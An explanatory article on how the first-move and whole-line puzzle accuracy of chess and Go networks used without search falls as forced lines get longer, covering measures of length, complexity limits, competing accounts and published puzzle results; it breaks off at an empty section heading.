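# How the accuracy of chess and Go networks without search changes with the length of forced lines

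## Networks that choose a move without search

Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are open-source programs that play chess and Go, respectively, at a superhuman level. Each combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the result from a given position, with a tree search, which explores possible continuations. The network can also play alone, picking its move from a single evaluation of the position. Networks used this way are strong, but they tend to miss more solutions to tactics, forced mates and stone-capturing problems as the required sequences of exact moves get longer. Researchers study this decline because it bears on whether a network can compute future moves internally in one pass over its input, and how many.

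### Policy, value and search

Both programs follow the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Each program's network takes in the position and has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability. The value head estimates the result of the game, and Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

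Monte Carlo tree search uses both the policy head and the value head. It builds a tree of continuations one position at a time, and each position it evaluates counts as one visit. To choose the next position, it starts from the current one and follows the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value estimate of the positions already examined after that move. U is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves to which the policy head gives a high probability and smaller for moves that already have many visits. When the search reaches its visit limit, the program plays the move with the most visits.

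*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes a chess endgame with very few pieces in which Leela's policy and value heads rank two moves differently. Moving the queen to g1 wins, while moving it to a1 only draws. The policy head gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 0.1065 against 0.0974, so a program that relied on it alone would have missed the win. The value head rated the position after the winning move at 0.3477 and the position after the drawing move at 0.0067. After only a few steps of search, the winning move had the better evaluation.

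Training closes the loop between network and search. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe it for Leela, the program plays games against itself with the search switched on, and training then pushes the policy head towards the search's visit counts. If the search gave N(a) visits to move a, the target for that move is

π(a) = N(a) / Σ N(b),

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. Training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ π(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the policy head's own probability for the move. The value head learns to predict the final result of the game. A better network makes for a better search, whose visit counts then serve as better targets. For the newest Leela network with published searchless ratings, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, took the targets from games in which the search examined 600 positions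 per move. The policy head of that network therefore learned to reproduce, in one step, preferences that had taken a search of several hundred positions to form.

### Playing without the tree

A raw network is a trained network used without search, choosing a move from one evaluation of the position. It plays the move that the policy head ranks first. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes both this method and a second one, in which the program tries every legal move, runs the value head on each resulting position, and chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The second method usually plays better, but it needs one evaluation per legal move, about 20 on the conservative average that Monroe and colleagues use. Because it amounts to a search one move deep, the policy head is the cleaner test of how far ahead the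 network itself can calculate.

Another type of searchless network is trained without self-play. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a conventional chess engine with a powerful search, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They then trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, to predict the resulting 15 billion win percentages. The largest transformer has 270 million parameters. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

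When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a win percentage of 100, so nothing in the training data favoured a quick mate over a slow one. In one game, their smallest network had a mate in three available and started a mate in five.

In published ratings, the networks without search rank well above most human players and well below the same networks with search. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Both groups of researchers set their scale by fixing the 270-million-parameter network's rating at 2299.

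| Network | Policy head alone | Value head alone | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, T82 network (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, older convolutional network (Monroe and colleagues) | 2096 | 2168 | not given |
| Leela, Chessformer network (Monroe and colleagues) | 2374 | 2466 | not given |

Searching with 400 visits raises the T82 network's rating 566 points above that of its policy head alone, which implies a score of about 96% in a match between the two. Architecture has also made a large difference. The Chessformer network, a transformer built around the geometry of the chessboard, gains 278 points in policy-only play over a convolutional network of nearly the same size. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) had earlier reported a similar gain, with the raw policy of the project's BT4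 transformer rated 270 points above its strongest convolutional network. The Chessformer policy head also outplays the 270-million-parameter network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, while using less than a fiftieth of the computation per move.

These numbers are harder to translate into human playing strength. The network of Ruoss and colleagues that anchors the scale at 2299 reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a free chess server. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report a Lichess rating above 2600 for a Leela policy network. Sandmann and colleagues put the same network on Lichess and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time control. Their version drew its first five moves at random according to the policy's probabilities, which presumably weakened it, and ratings earned against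 bots and against people may not be comparable. A raw Leela network probably plays fast chess like a strong master, but a more precise estimate depends on its opponents.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, rank KataGo's latest network with a reliable rating at the time of their experiments among the top 100 European players without search, and above all humans with 4,096 visits. Even with that much search, it misjudges cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that form a loop. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, found that KataGo's policy head matched its own 400-visit search in 74.0% of undecided middle-game positions from games between strong amateurs. The amateurs' own moves matched the search in 39.5%. A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, since a Go position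 often has several moves of nearly equal value.

### Forced lines

Ratings average over whole games, and in much of a game several moves are good enough. In a forced line, by contrast, one side must find particular moves, and the other side's replies cannot avert the result. The length of such a line is counted in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Jenner and colleagues write "move" where others write "ply", so their "3rd move" is the second move of the player who starts.

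A puzzle in Razlighi and colleagues makes a good first example. White, to play, can win an undefended rook at once by taking it on e3. White has something better:

1. White's queen gives check on f7, where White offers it as a sacrifice.
2. Black's king goes to h8, in the corner.
3. White's queen gives check again on f8, a second sacrifice.
4. Black's rook takes the queen on f8.
5. White's rook takes on f8 and gives checkmate.

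The line is five plies long, and White plays three of them. It is also the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides, which in a puzzle is the recorded solution. At the first ply, White is about to give up the queen even though White could take a free rook, and only the last ply justifies the sacrifice.

Go has the same kind of forced lines, based on liberties. A liberty is an empty point next to a group of stones, and a group with no liberties is removed from the board. In the following example, letters mark the columns from the left edge and numbers mark the rows from the bottom. White has one stone, on C2, and Black has stones on B1, B2 and C3. The white stone has two liberties, C1 and D2, and it is Black's turn.

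1. Black plays D2, which leaves the white stone one liberty, C1.
2. White extends to C1. The two white stones now have one liberty between them, D1.
3. Black plays D1 and captures both.

If White plays elsewhere at the second ply, Black captures the single stone with C1. Black's move order also matters, because if Black starts with C1, White extends to D2, has three liberties, and escapes.

### Four measures of length

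Both examples are easy to measure because the line ends in a clear result. Most lines end less clearly, and researchers have used four different measures.

The simplest measure of a forced line's length is the number of moves in the recorded solution. Lichess publishes a large database of puzzles with their solutions, so this number is readily available. But some solutions end in a decisive gain of material rather than mate, and for those the count doesn't measure how far away the end of the game is.

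Distance to mate is the number of plies to checkmate when the winning side mates as fast as possible and the losing side delays mate as long as possible. It is known exactly for endgames with up to seven pieces, which researchers have solved and stored in databases called tablebases. In other positions, an engine has to prove the mate.

Required search depth is the shallowest depth at which a reference engine chooses the solution's first move. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, the "critical depth" at which Stockfish first finds the best move, as the main component of a score for how counter-intuitive a position is. Required search depth is the closest measure of how far ahead a player must look in a position, but it also depends on the engine, because modern engines follow some lines beyond their nominal depth and cut others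 short.

For solved chess endgames, Haque and colleagues introduced decision depth, the number of plies to mate that separates a right move from a wrong one. In a winning position, it equals the distance to mate. A drawn position has no forced mate and therefore no distance to mate, but if some moves lose, its decision depth is the longest distance to mate after any of them. For example, if one move loses in 12 plies and another in 40, the decision depth is 40.

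The four measures can differ widely even in a simple endgame. White has a king on c3 and a queen on e2; Black has a king on h7 and a rook on a8. White moves the queen to e4, checking the king and attacking the rook. Black's king has to move, and White takes the rook. A puzzle collection would record two White moves, or three plies. An engine that looks three plies ahead at every move would find the check, and one that follows checks and captures past its nominal depth might choose it at depth one. A king and queen can need up to ten more moves to mate a lone king, so the distance to mate may be as high as 23 plies. Since White is winning, the decision depth is the same. On a graph of accuracy against length, this easy fork could therefore appear at one, three or around twenty plies.

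### Scoring rules and puzzle ratings

Researchers also differ on what counts as solving a problem. Razlighi and colleagues measure first-move accuracy, the share of problems in which the network's top choice is the first move of the solution. Whole-line accuracy is the share in which the network finds every move required of its side, with the opponent's recorded replies played in between. Ruoss and colleagues require the complete sequence to match. Sandmann and colleagues and Leela Chess Zero also accept a different move if it gives checkmate. Lichess does too, according to *D-Skill* (2026), and ends the puzzle at the first wrong move.

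The scoring rule alone can make accuracy fall as lines get longer. Suppose a network finds each required move with probability p, independently of the other moves and of the line's length. Its first-move accuracy is then p at every length, while its whole-line accuracy is pⁿ for a line with n required moves. If p is 0.95, whole-line accuracy is 95% for one move, 86% for three and 74% for six. The formula is only a rough guide, because real moves within a line are not independent, and later ones are often easier because less of the line remains. Still, a fall in whole-line accuracy does not by itself show that the first move has become harder to find.

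A network that finds a complete solution may not have computed it all at the start, because it evaluates a new position from scratch after each reply from the opponent. In the double queen sacrifice, it would make three separate evaluations, and the last would only require finding a mate in one. First-move accuracy avoids this problem, but a network may play the first check simply because such checks are often good.

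A Lichess puzzle's rating is only loosely connected to the length of its solution. Ruoss and colleagues explain that the ratings, which run from 399 to 2867 in their set, reflect how often people solve each puzzle. A long series of obvious checks can therefore get a lower rating than a short solution that begins with a quiet, unnatural move. The 200 test puzzles in *D-Skill* have ratings from 649 to 1987, although all of them ask for one or two moves from the solver and 179 ask for exactly two. The Leela Chess Zero project tested its networks on puzzles rated 2200 to 2800 and noted that some required eight consecutive only-moves while others were as simple as a mate in four.

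## What different accounts predict for longer lines

A tree search can work on a longer line by evaluating more positions, but a raw network cannot. The T82 network, which Sandmann and colleagues studied, has 15 layers, and every position passes through all 15, whether the solution is mate in one or mate in ten. Most of the computation within a layer runs in parallel, so one pass has a bounded number of serial steps, each building on the last. If working out a forced line takes at least one serial step per move, some lines must be too long for the network. Complexity theory makes this argument precise, but only for boards of unlimited size.

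### The argument for a limit

Fraenkel (1996), in *Combinatorial Games*, explains that asking whether White can win means asking whether there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, and so on until White has won. Each further move lengthens the chain. A chess player needs to find a subtree of possibilities with an answer to each reply, whereas someone planning a short route through a list of cities needs to find only one path through the tree.

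Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it applies to chess on an n×n board rather than an 8×8 one. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this version of chess is EXPTIME-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. As Demaine describes it in *Playing Games with Algorithms* (2001), their version gives each side one king, lets the numbers of other pieces grow with the board, and allows the pieces to start anywhere. The proof builds positions in which chess moves simulate a game played on a logical formula. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the construction. Rook moves set variables to true or false, and once a certain formula comes out true, a white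 queen can leave its enclosure and reach a part of the board where it gives mate.

Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that n×n Go is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Robson (1983) strengthened this using positions that involve ko, where two players could keep capturing and recapturing a stone forever if the rules allowed it. Under the usual ko rule, which forbids immediate recapture, n×n Go is EXPTIME-complete. Robson's proof does not cover the stricter "superko" rule, which forbids a return to any earlier position of the whole board. Wolfe's *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* cites a result by Crâşmaru and Tromp that even ladders, in which one side repeatedly threatens to capture and the chase can run across the whole board, are PSPACE-complete in general.

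The length of the line itself affects how hard the problem is. Deciding whether White has a mate in k takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) notes that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete once k can be large. A program that tries everything examines about b^(2k−1) lines, where b is the number of legal moves in a position, so each extra move multiplies the work by b². Scott proved in *On the parameterized complexity of finding short winning strategies in combinatorial games* that the problem of winning within k moves is complete for a class called AW[*]. This means that the running time of any algorithm for the problem probably includes the board size raised to a power that grows with k.

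In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can, if the precision of their internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and outputs whether the count reaches a set number. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, and constant depth means this length doesn't grow with the size of the input. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) gives the same limit for an idealised transformer whose attention spreads evenly over the highest-scoring inputs.

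Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits can solve only problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, and EXPTIME-complete problems have none. So no transformer of this kind, with a fixed number of layers, can judge every position correctly in n×n chess, or in n×n Go under the usual ko rule, as n grows. Unlike most of Merrill and Sabharwal's own examples, such as solving systems of linear equations, this conclusion doesn't rest on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. They also suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. If so, the limits would also apply to convolutional networks.

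### Why real boards remain open

These results don't set a limit for an 8×8 or 19×19 board. Demaine points out that standard checkers, like many classic games, is finite, so in theory a program could play it perfectly in constant time by looking up each position in a table. The same is true of chess and Go, although the table would be far too large to build. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their limits hold only for large enough inputs and leave open whether transformers can solve hard problems at small sizes. The limits also concern exact solutions, so a network that solves 95% of the puzzles in a collection does not conflict with them.

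A network could in principle examine all continuations in parallel, which would take little extra depth but a great deal of width, so its number of layers does not determine how many plies it can look ahead. With 20 legal moves in each position, a mate in two (three plies) involves 8,000 continuations, a mate in three 3.2 million, and a mate in four 1.28 billion. No current network is wide enough for that, but a forced line can involve far fewer continuations. If each check leaves the opponent a single legal reply, and the attacker has only two or three checks to consider at each move, a mate in four involves a few dozen lines. Solutions of the same length can therefore need vastly different amounts of computation.

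In some long lines, a player can find the right move without working through the whole line. *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) gives the example of a game in which players take turns subtracting a whole number from 1 to t from a score, and whoever reaches zero wins. The right move is to subtract the remainder when the score is divided by t + 1. If the score is 1,000,002 and t is 3, the player should subtract 2. Finding this move takes one division, even though the game then lasts another 500,000 turns.

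Chess has shortcuts too. Suppose it is White's turn, White has a pawn on the third rank, five moves from promotion, and Black has only a king to stop it. If White's king is too far away to help, Black catches the pawn if the black king is within five moves of the promotion square. The race can last ten plies, but comparing the two distances is enough to determine the result. A network that has learned this comparison would get the position right without computing any of the moves.

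The theorems guarantee failures on large enough boards but do not predict how accuracy changes between a mate in two and a mate in five. That change depends on how the network computes its move.

### Four accounts of the misses

Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in Leela, meaning computation that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. They left open how look-ahead combines with simpler heuristics, and the four accounts below are different possible answers. In each, n is the number of moves the solver must make, so the line is 2n − 1 plies long, and accuracy means first-move accuracy.

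On the fixed-horizon account, the network can work out any line of up to k plies and nothing longer. Its accuracy would hold steady up to k plies, then drop at once to the level of a shallow rule, such as playing the most promising check. A network with a horizon of five plies would just be able to work out the double queen sacrifice described earlier, but not a version that starts one White move earlier.

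The horizon probably varies between positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's policy network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. Such variation would make average accuracy decline gradually even if accuracy dropped sharply at the horizon in each position. For example, if accuracy is 95% within the horizon and 30% beyond it, and horizons of three, five, seven and nine plies are equally common, average accuracy falls in a straight line from 95% at two moves to 30% at six.

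**Error at each step.** Here the network has no set limit, but each step of its calculation can go wrong. Let r be the probability that a step is correct, and suppose that the steps are independent and that a line with n required moves takes n of them. The whole calculation is correct with probability rⁿ. When it isn't, the network falls back on a guess, which is right with probability g. First-move accuracy is then

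A(n) = rⁿ + (1 − rⁿ)g = g + (1 − g)rⁿ.

The curve declines smoothly towards g. Each further move shrinks the margin over guessing, A(n) − g, by the same factor r, so the logarithm of the margin falls linearly. The assumptions are questionable, since later steps may be less reliable than earlier ones, which would make the curve steeper. But a mistake late in a calculation often leaves the first move unchanged. For example, a network that misjudges which of two mates follows a sacrifice will still play the sacrifice. Because r reflects only the mistakes that change the choice of move, it may be well above the network's reliability on single steps.

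**Recalled patterns.** On this account, the network recognises a type of position and plays the move that usually works there. Its accuracy depends on how common the motif was in training, whatever the length of the line. In the classic smothered mate, for example, White drives the king into the corner with knight checks, sacrifices the queen next to it so that a rook must capture, and mates with the knight because the king's own pieces block every escape. The full version takes four White moves, or seven plies, and many club players know it by heart. A network could find it more reliably than an unusual mate in two.

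If networks solve these positions by recognizing familiar motifs, accuracy could still fall with length, because longer solutions may tend to involve rarer motifs. It could also rise if a familiar long pattern makes up a large part of the test set. A researcher could test this account by comparing accuracy on common and rare motifs at the same length.

**Competing preference.** The network may find the solution but play another move because a learned preference for other kinds of move outweighs it. Suppose, as a simplification, that each move's score is the sum of what calculation contributes and what the network has learned about moves of that kind. If calculation adds three points to a queen sacrifice and the learned preference subtracts four, the sacrifice scores minus one and the network prefers a quiet move that scores zero. On this account, misses would cluster in certain kinds of move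 at every line length. Sandmann and colleagues argue for this account using forgotten puzzles, whose solution is the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Of these puzzles, 57% involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solves.

The table shows what the four accounts would look like with made-up but plausible numbers.

| First-move accuracy (%) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
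|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | 95 | 95 | 95 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Error at each step | 93 | 87 | 81 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
| Recalled patterns | 90 | 85 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 55 |
| Competing preference | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

The fixed-horizon row assumes a horizon of five plies, with 95% accuracy inside it and 30% beyond. The row for errors at each step assumes r = 0.9 and g = 0.3. The row for recalled patterns assumes 95% accuracy on common motifs and 45% on rare ones, with common motifs making up 90%, 80%, 50%, 70%, 30% and 20% of the problems for n = 1 to 6. The rise at n = 4 reflects familiar patterns of that length, such as the smothered mate. The row for the competing preference assumes 70% accuracy on sacrifices and 97% on all other problems, with sacrifices making up 30% of the problems at every length.

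The last two rows depend heavily on how the test set was built. If the share of sacrifices rose from 30% at one move to 60% at six, the bottom row would fall from 89% to 81%, even though the network was no worse at either kind of problem. Splitting the results by type of move would reveal this, because accuracy within each type would be the same at every length. With a fixed horizon or accumulating errors, accuracy would fall within each type as lines got longer.

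More than one account may be right. If calculation supports the correct move less strongly as lines get longer, a constant bias against sacrifices will outweigh that support more often. Accuracy would then fall fastest with length on lines that begin with a sacrifice, and barely at all on lines that begin with a natural-looking move. Experiments that add computation can help distinguish the accounts, since extra steps should improve accuracy most where the network had too few.

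### What whole-line scoring adds

The curves above describe accuracy on the first move only. Scoring the whole line adds the pⁿ decline described earlier, even if the network's look-ahead does not get worse in longer lines. A network that gets each move right 90% of the time completes 0.9³ = 73% of the solutions with three required moves and 0.9⁵ = 59% of those with five.

This is the same as the curve for per-step errors when g is zero. A geometric fall in whole-line accuracy is therefore equally consistent with a network whose internal calculation becomes less reliable with distance and one that is equally reliable at every length but must get more moves right in longer lines. First-move accuracy can be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

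When only whole-line accuracy is reported, its nth root gives a rough accuracy per move for a line of n moves. Whole-line accuracies of 73% at three moves and 59% at five both give 90% per move, so those results show no decline in accuracy per move. If accuracy at five moves were 45% instead, the figure would be 85% per move, which suggests a real loss. This method assumes that errors on different moves are independent, but errors within one puzzle probably go together. Suppose the network always finds every move in half of the puzzles and finds each move with 80% probability in the other half. The average per move is still 90%, but whole-line accuracy is 76% at three moves and 66% at five. If the network instead got either all of a solution right or none of it, with the same average per move, whole-line accuracy would be 90% at any length.

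A real decline in first-move accuracy compounds the scoring effect. If errors are independent, whole-line accuracy is the product A(n) × A(n − 1) × … × A(1), because the line ahead gets shorter with each move. The table's figures for errors at each step give a first-move accuracy of 67% at six moves, but a whole-line accuracy of only 24%.

Recording the move at which the network goes wrong also helps distinguish the accounts. With the five-ply horizon in the table, a puzzle with four required moves is hard only at the start, because after one correct move the rest of the line fits within the horizon. About 94% of failures would come at the first move. If the network instead had a constant 90% accuracy per move, 29% of failures would come at the first move and the rest would be spread over the other three.

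## Chess puzzles from real games

Researchers need first-move and whole-line accuracy on the same puzzles to separate a real loss of look-ahead from the effect of scoring. Razlighi and colleagues published both for 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and grouped the puzzles by distance to mate and by required search depth. They started with two existing models, a general-purpose image editor and a generator of short videos, and trained both further on three million puzzles.

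### Reading a move from a picture

Each model receives a picture of the board and redraws it with two squares tinted, blue for the square the piece leaves and red for the square it goes to. A simple program then finds the move by locating the strongest blue and the strongest red. The models never receive the rules of chess, and an illegal move counts as a miss. The image model learned to mark only the first move of each solution, while the video model learned to draw up to eight plies, including the opponent's replies and the board after each move. In the tests below, the video model makes a new drawing for each position, and only the first move in the drawing counts.

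Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The image model normally takes 20 steps and the video model 30, and each step is a pass through the network. Razlighi and colleagues found that stopping after one step raised first-move accuracy from 56.4% to 63.9% for the video model and from 56.0% to 62.5% for the image model. After one step, the picture is a blend of all the candidate moves, each tinted roughly in proportion to its probability, so the strongest marks usually show the most likely move. The full process instead picks one move at random, with the same probabilities. A one-step model therefore works much like a raw network. The results below come from one-step models unless stated otherwise.

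The researchers put all puzzles from the same game in either the training set or the test set. They spread the test puzzles over eight rating bands, from below 1000 to above 2500, so the test is probably harder than a random sample of Lichess puzzles.

### Whole solutions and first moves

Whole-line accuracy falls steeply as the solver has to find more moves.

| Moves required of the solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
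|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 859 | 4,547 | about 3,310 | about 1,280 |
| Image model, whole line (%) | 90.2 | 47.0 | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Video model, whole line (%) | 92.2 | 49.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Video model, accuracy per move (%) | 92 | 70 | 64 | 63 |
| Video model, first move (%) | 92.2 | about 65 | 57.4 | 57.1 |

Razlighi and colleagues give the whole-line accuracies and the first-move accuracies for solutions of three moves and of four or more. The other figures follow from their totals. Of the 10,000 solutions, 9,141 continue after the first move and 4,594 after the second, so 859 have one move and 4,547 have two. The remaining figures follow from the overall accuracies, which also imply an average of about 4.5 moves in the group with four or more. The accuracy per move is the nth root of the whole-line accuracy, where n is the number of moves.

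The video model's whole-line accuracy halves from three-move solutions to those with four or more moves, while its first-move accuracy stays at 57%. Almost all of this fall occurs because longer solutions have more moves to get right. After a correct first move, the model completes 45% of the three-move solutions and 22% of the longer ones, which works out at about 67% and 65% accuracy for each remaining move.

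The first move is harder to find in three-move puzzles than in two-move puzzles, with accuracy about eight points lower. The much larger drop from one-move to two-move puzzles mostly reflects a change in the kind of puzzle. Nearly all the one-move puzzles are mates in one, whereas about four-fifths of the two-move puzzles do not end in mate.

The image model's misses also cluster within puzzles. It completes 38.3% of all solutions, more than the 33.1% that Razlighi and colleagues calculate it would complete if its misses were independent from move to move. The moves in some puzzles are evidently all easy or all hard for the model.

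In puzzles with more than one move, the video model finds 66.0% of the later moves but only about 61% of the first moves. Its first-move accuracy across all puzzles is higher, at 63.9%, because that figure includes the easy mates in one, which have no later moves. Later moves are easier even though the image model never trained on positions from the middle of a solution and the video model drew them only as part of a longer clip.

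Strict scoring has very little effect on the measured accuracy. Razlighi and colleagues used Stockfish to check whether the models had found equally good moves that the recorded solutions left out. Such moves exist in 0.2% of the first positions and 0.7% of the later ones, and accepting them raises the video model's whole-line accuracy from 40.5% to 40.9%.

### Forced mates

Grouping the puzzles by distance to mate gives a gentler curve, because here only the first move counts.

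| First-move accuracy (%) | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 or more | No mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 853 | 944 | 313 | 90 | 7,800 |
| Image model | 90.4 | 85.3 | 69.6 | 64.4 | 56.4 |
| Video model | 92.4 | 87.2 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 57.5 |

This decline cannot come from errors compounding over the solver's moves. The first move of a mate is harder for the models to find when the mate is further away, or at least in the kinds of puzzle that tend to have longer mates.

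The video model's accuracy on mates in two is 0.94 times its accuracy on mates in one. The ratio for the next step, to mates in three, is 0.88, and for the step to mates in four or more it is 0.84. The falling ratios suggest that each extra move reduces accuracy by a larger proportion than the last, but the samples are too small to show this. The last group has 90 puzzles, which gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points around its accuracy, so the true last ratio could be well above 0.9. A constant ratio of 0.925 would give accuracies of 85.5%, 79.1% and 73.1% after mates in one, all within the intervals around the measured values. The data are consistent with both a constant error rate per step and one that grows with distance. They fit a single fixed horizon less well, since accuracy already falls between mates in one and mates in two and keeps falling after that.

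The model solves 64.4% of the puzzles with the longest mates and 57.5% of those without a mate, a difference within the margin of error. Mates in three are much easier for it than puzzles without a mate. Whether a puzzle ends in mate affects accuracy at least as much as its length does. Mating lines usually consist of checks, and a model trained on millions of puzzles can learn to favour checks near an exposed king.

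Combining this table with the previous one gives a rough estimate of the video model's first-move accuracy on the 7,800 puzzles without a mate, assuming that a mate in n has n solver moves. It is about 59% for solutions with two moves, 55% for three, and 57% for four or more. So outside forced mates, first-move accuracy barely changes with length. One likely reason is that the recorded length of these puzzles is a poorer measure of how far ahead a player must look. A solution that wins a rook may include two more moves that only capture it, and a player can choose the first move without foreseeing them. In a mate, every move is needed to show that the first one works.

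### Required search depth

The third grouping sorts the puzzles by required search depth, measured with Stockfish 19. Again, only the first move counts. Razlighi and colleagues compare the models with simple rules on the same puzzles. The one-ply rule gives mate if it can, makes the best capture if it can't, and gives check if there is no capture. The copying rule finds the 16 training positions that differ from the puzzle on the fewest squares and plays the most common move among them.

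| Required search depth | Number of puzzles | Video model (%) | Image model (%) | One-ply rule (%) | Copying rule (%) | Random legal move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 42.3 | 29.2 | 5.6 |
| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 4.9 |
| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1 | 41.5 | 23.6 | 20.3 | 4.8 |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0 | 37.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8 | 39.3 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 5.1 |

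The video model's accuracy drops by 22 points after depth one and then stays between 41% and 48%. The small rise at the end is weak evidence of improvement, because the last figure has an interval of about ±8 points. The one-ply rule also loses 19 points after depth one, so most of the early drop is not specific to the model. Puzzles that Stockfish solves at depth one contain more obvious captures and mates, which makes them easier for almost any method. The video model's lead over the rule shrinks only from 27 points at depth one to about 21 at depths of ten or more.

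Even at depths of ten to thirty, the video model is right nearly twice as often as the best simple rule in the table. This contradicts the fixed-horizon account, on which accuracy beyond the horizon would fall to the level of a shallow rule. But the result does not show that the model looks ten plies ahead, because Stockfish may need depth ten to rule out a tempting alternative even when the right move looks good from the start. The measure can also understate a puzzle's depth. At depth one, Stockfish follows captures until the position is quiet and then applies an evaluation network trained on deeper searches, so it may choose the right move for a reason that has little to do with the solution.

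The three curves differ in shape because each groups the same puzzles differently. For example, a five-move combination that wins a knight belongs in the last column of the whole-line table and among the puzzles without a mate, but its required search depth may be one if its first move is a natural capture. The whole-line curve falls fastest because every move must be correct, so the chances of success on each move multiply. The mate curve is based on the distance to checkmate and doesn't involve that multiplication. More than three-quarters of the puzzles fall into the first group of the depth curve, which is nearly flat after that.

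### Puzzle rating as a confounder

Longer and deeper puzzles also tend to be harder in other ways. The 462 puzzles that need a search depth of six or more have a mean Lichess rating of 2232, compared with 1649 for the rest. The models complete far fewer of the highly rated puzzles. The image model, for example, completes 89.8% of those rated below 1000 and 3.8% of those rated above 2500, a larger gap than between puzzles with the shortest and longest solutions.

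The video model finds the first move in 42.2% of the 462 deep puzzles, about 23 percentage points below its accuracy on the other puzzles. When Razlighi and colleagues compare deep puzzles only with others in the same rating band, the gap shrinks to 2.4 points. For the image model, it shrinks from about 25 points to 8.3. Most of the apparent effect of depth therefore disappears when the puzzles compared are similarly hard for people.

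However, adjusting for rating can remove too much. People fail puzzles partly because the lines are long, so a puzzle's rating partly reflects their length. Suppose two puzzles are both rated 2200, but Stockfish solves one at depth one and the other at depth twelve. The shallow puzzle must be hard for some other reason, such as a first move that looks like a blunder, while the deep one probably has a more natural first move. Comparing puzzles within a rating band therefore sets deep lines with natural first moves against shallow lines with unnatural ones, which understates the effect of depth itself. That effect is probably between 2 and 23 points for the video model and between 8 and 25 for the image model.

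A better adjustment would match puzzles on features of the first move, such as whether it is a check, a capture or a sacrifice, and then vary the length. Razlighi and colleagues come closest to this in their results on sacrifices. On the 1,001 test puzzles that Lichess tags as sacrifices, the video model's first-move accuracy is 55.6%, about eight points below its overall figure. On the 699 where the first move gives up material, it is 52.6%. On the 139 sacrifice puzzles that need a depth of six or more, it is 42.4%, almost the same as on deep puzzles in general. If a learned bias against sacrifices lowered accuracy most in long lines, the model should have done worse on deep sacrifices than on deep puzzles in general.

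This is weak evidence against the competing-preference account, because these models' training was unlikely to produce a bias against sacrifices. They trained only on puzzles, where some tactic always works and sacrifices are common, whereas Leela's networks train on whole games, where most sacrifices are mistakes.

The same puzzles can be used to test whether the models merely copy moves from similar positions, since their accuracy should then collapse on unfamiliar boards. On the 1,757 puzzles that differ from every training position on at least 13 squares, the video model is right 59.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% overall. Copying the move from the nearest training position is right only 8.7% of the time on these 1,757 puzzles. Razlighi and colleagues also removed or shifted one piece so that a different move became best. The video model kept its old move on 37.0% of these boards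 and found the new best move on 45.5%. When a similar change left the best move the same, the model kept its move 95.8% of the time.

These tests rule out copying whole positions, but the networks could still be recognising motifs. A back-rank mate forms much the same pattern whatever stands on the other side of the board. Moving one piece often destroys one motif and creates another, and a good pattern recogniser would respond to that too.

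### Dedicated networks by puzzle rating

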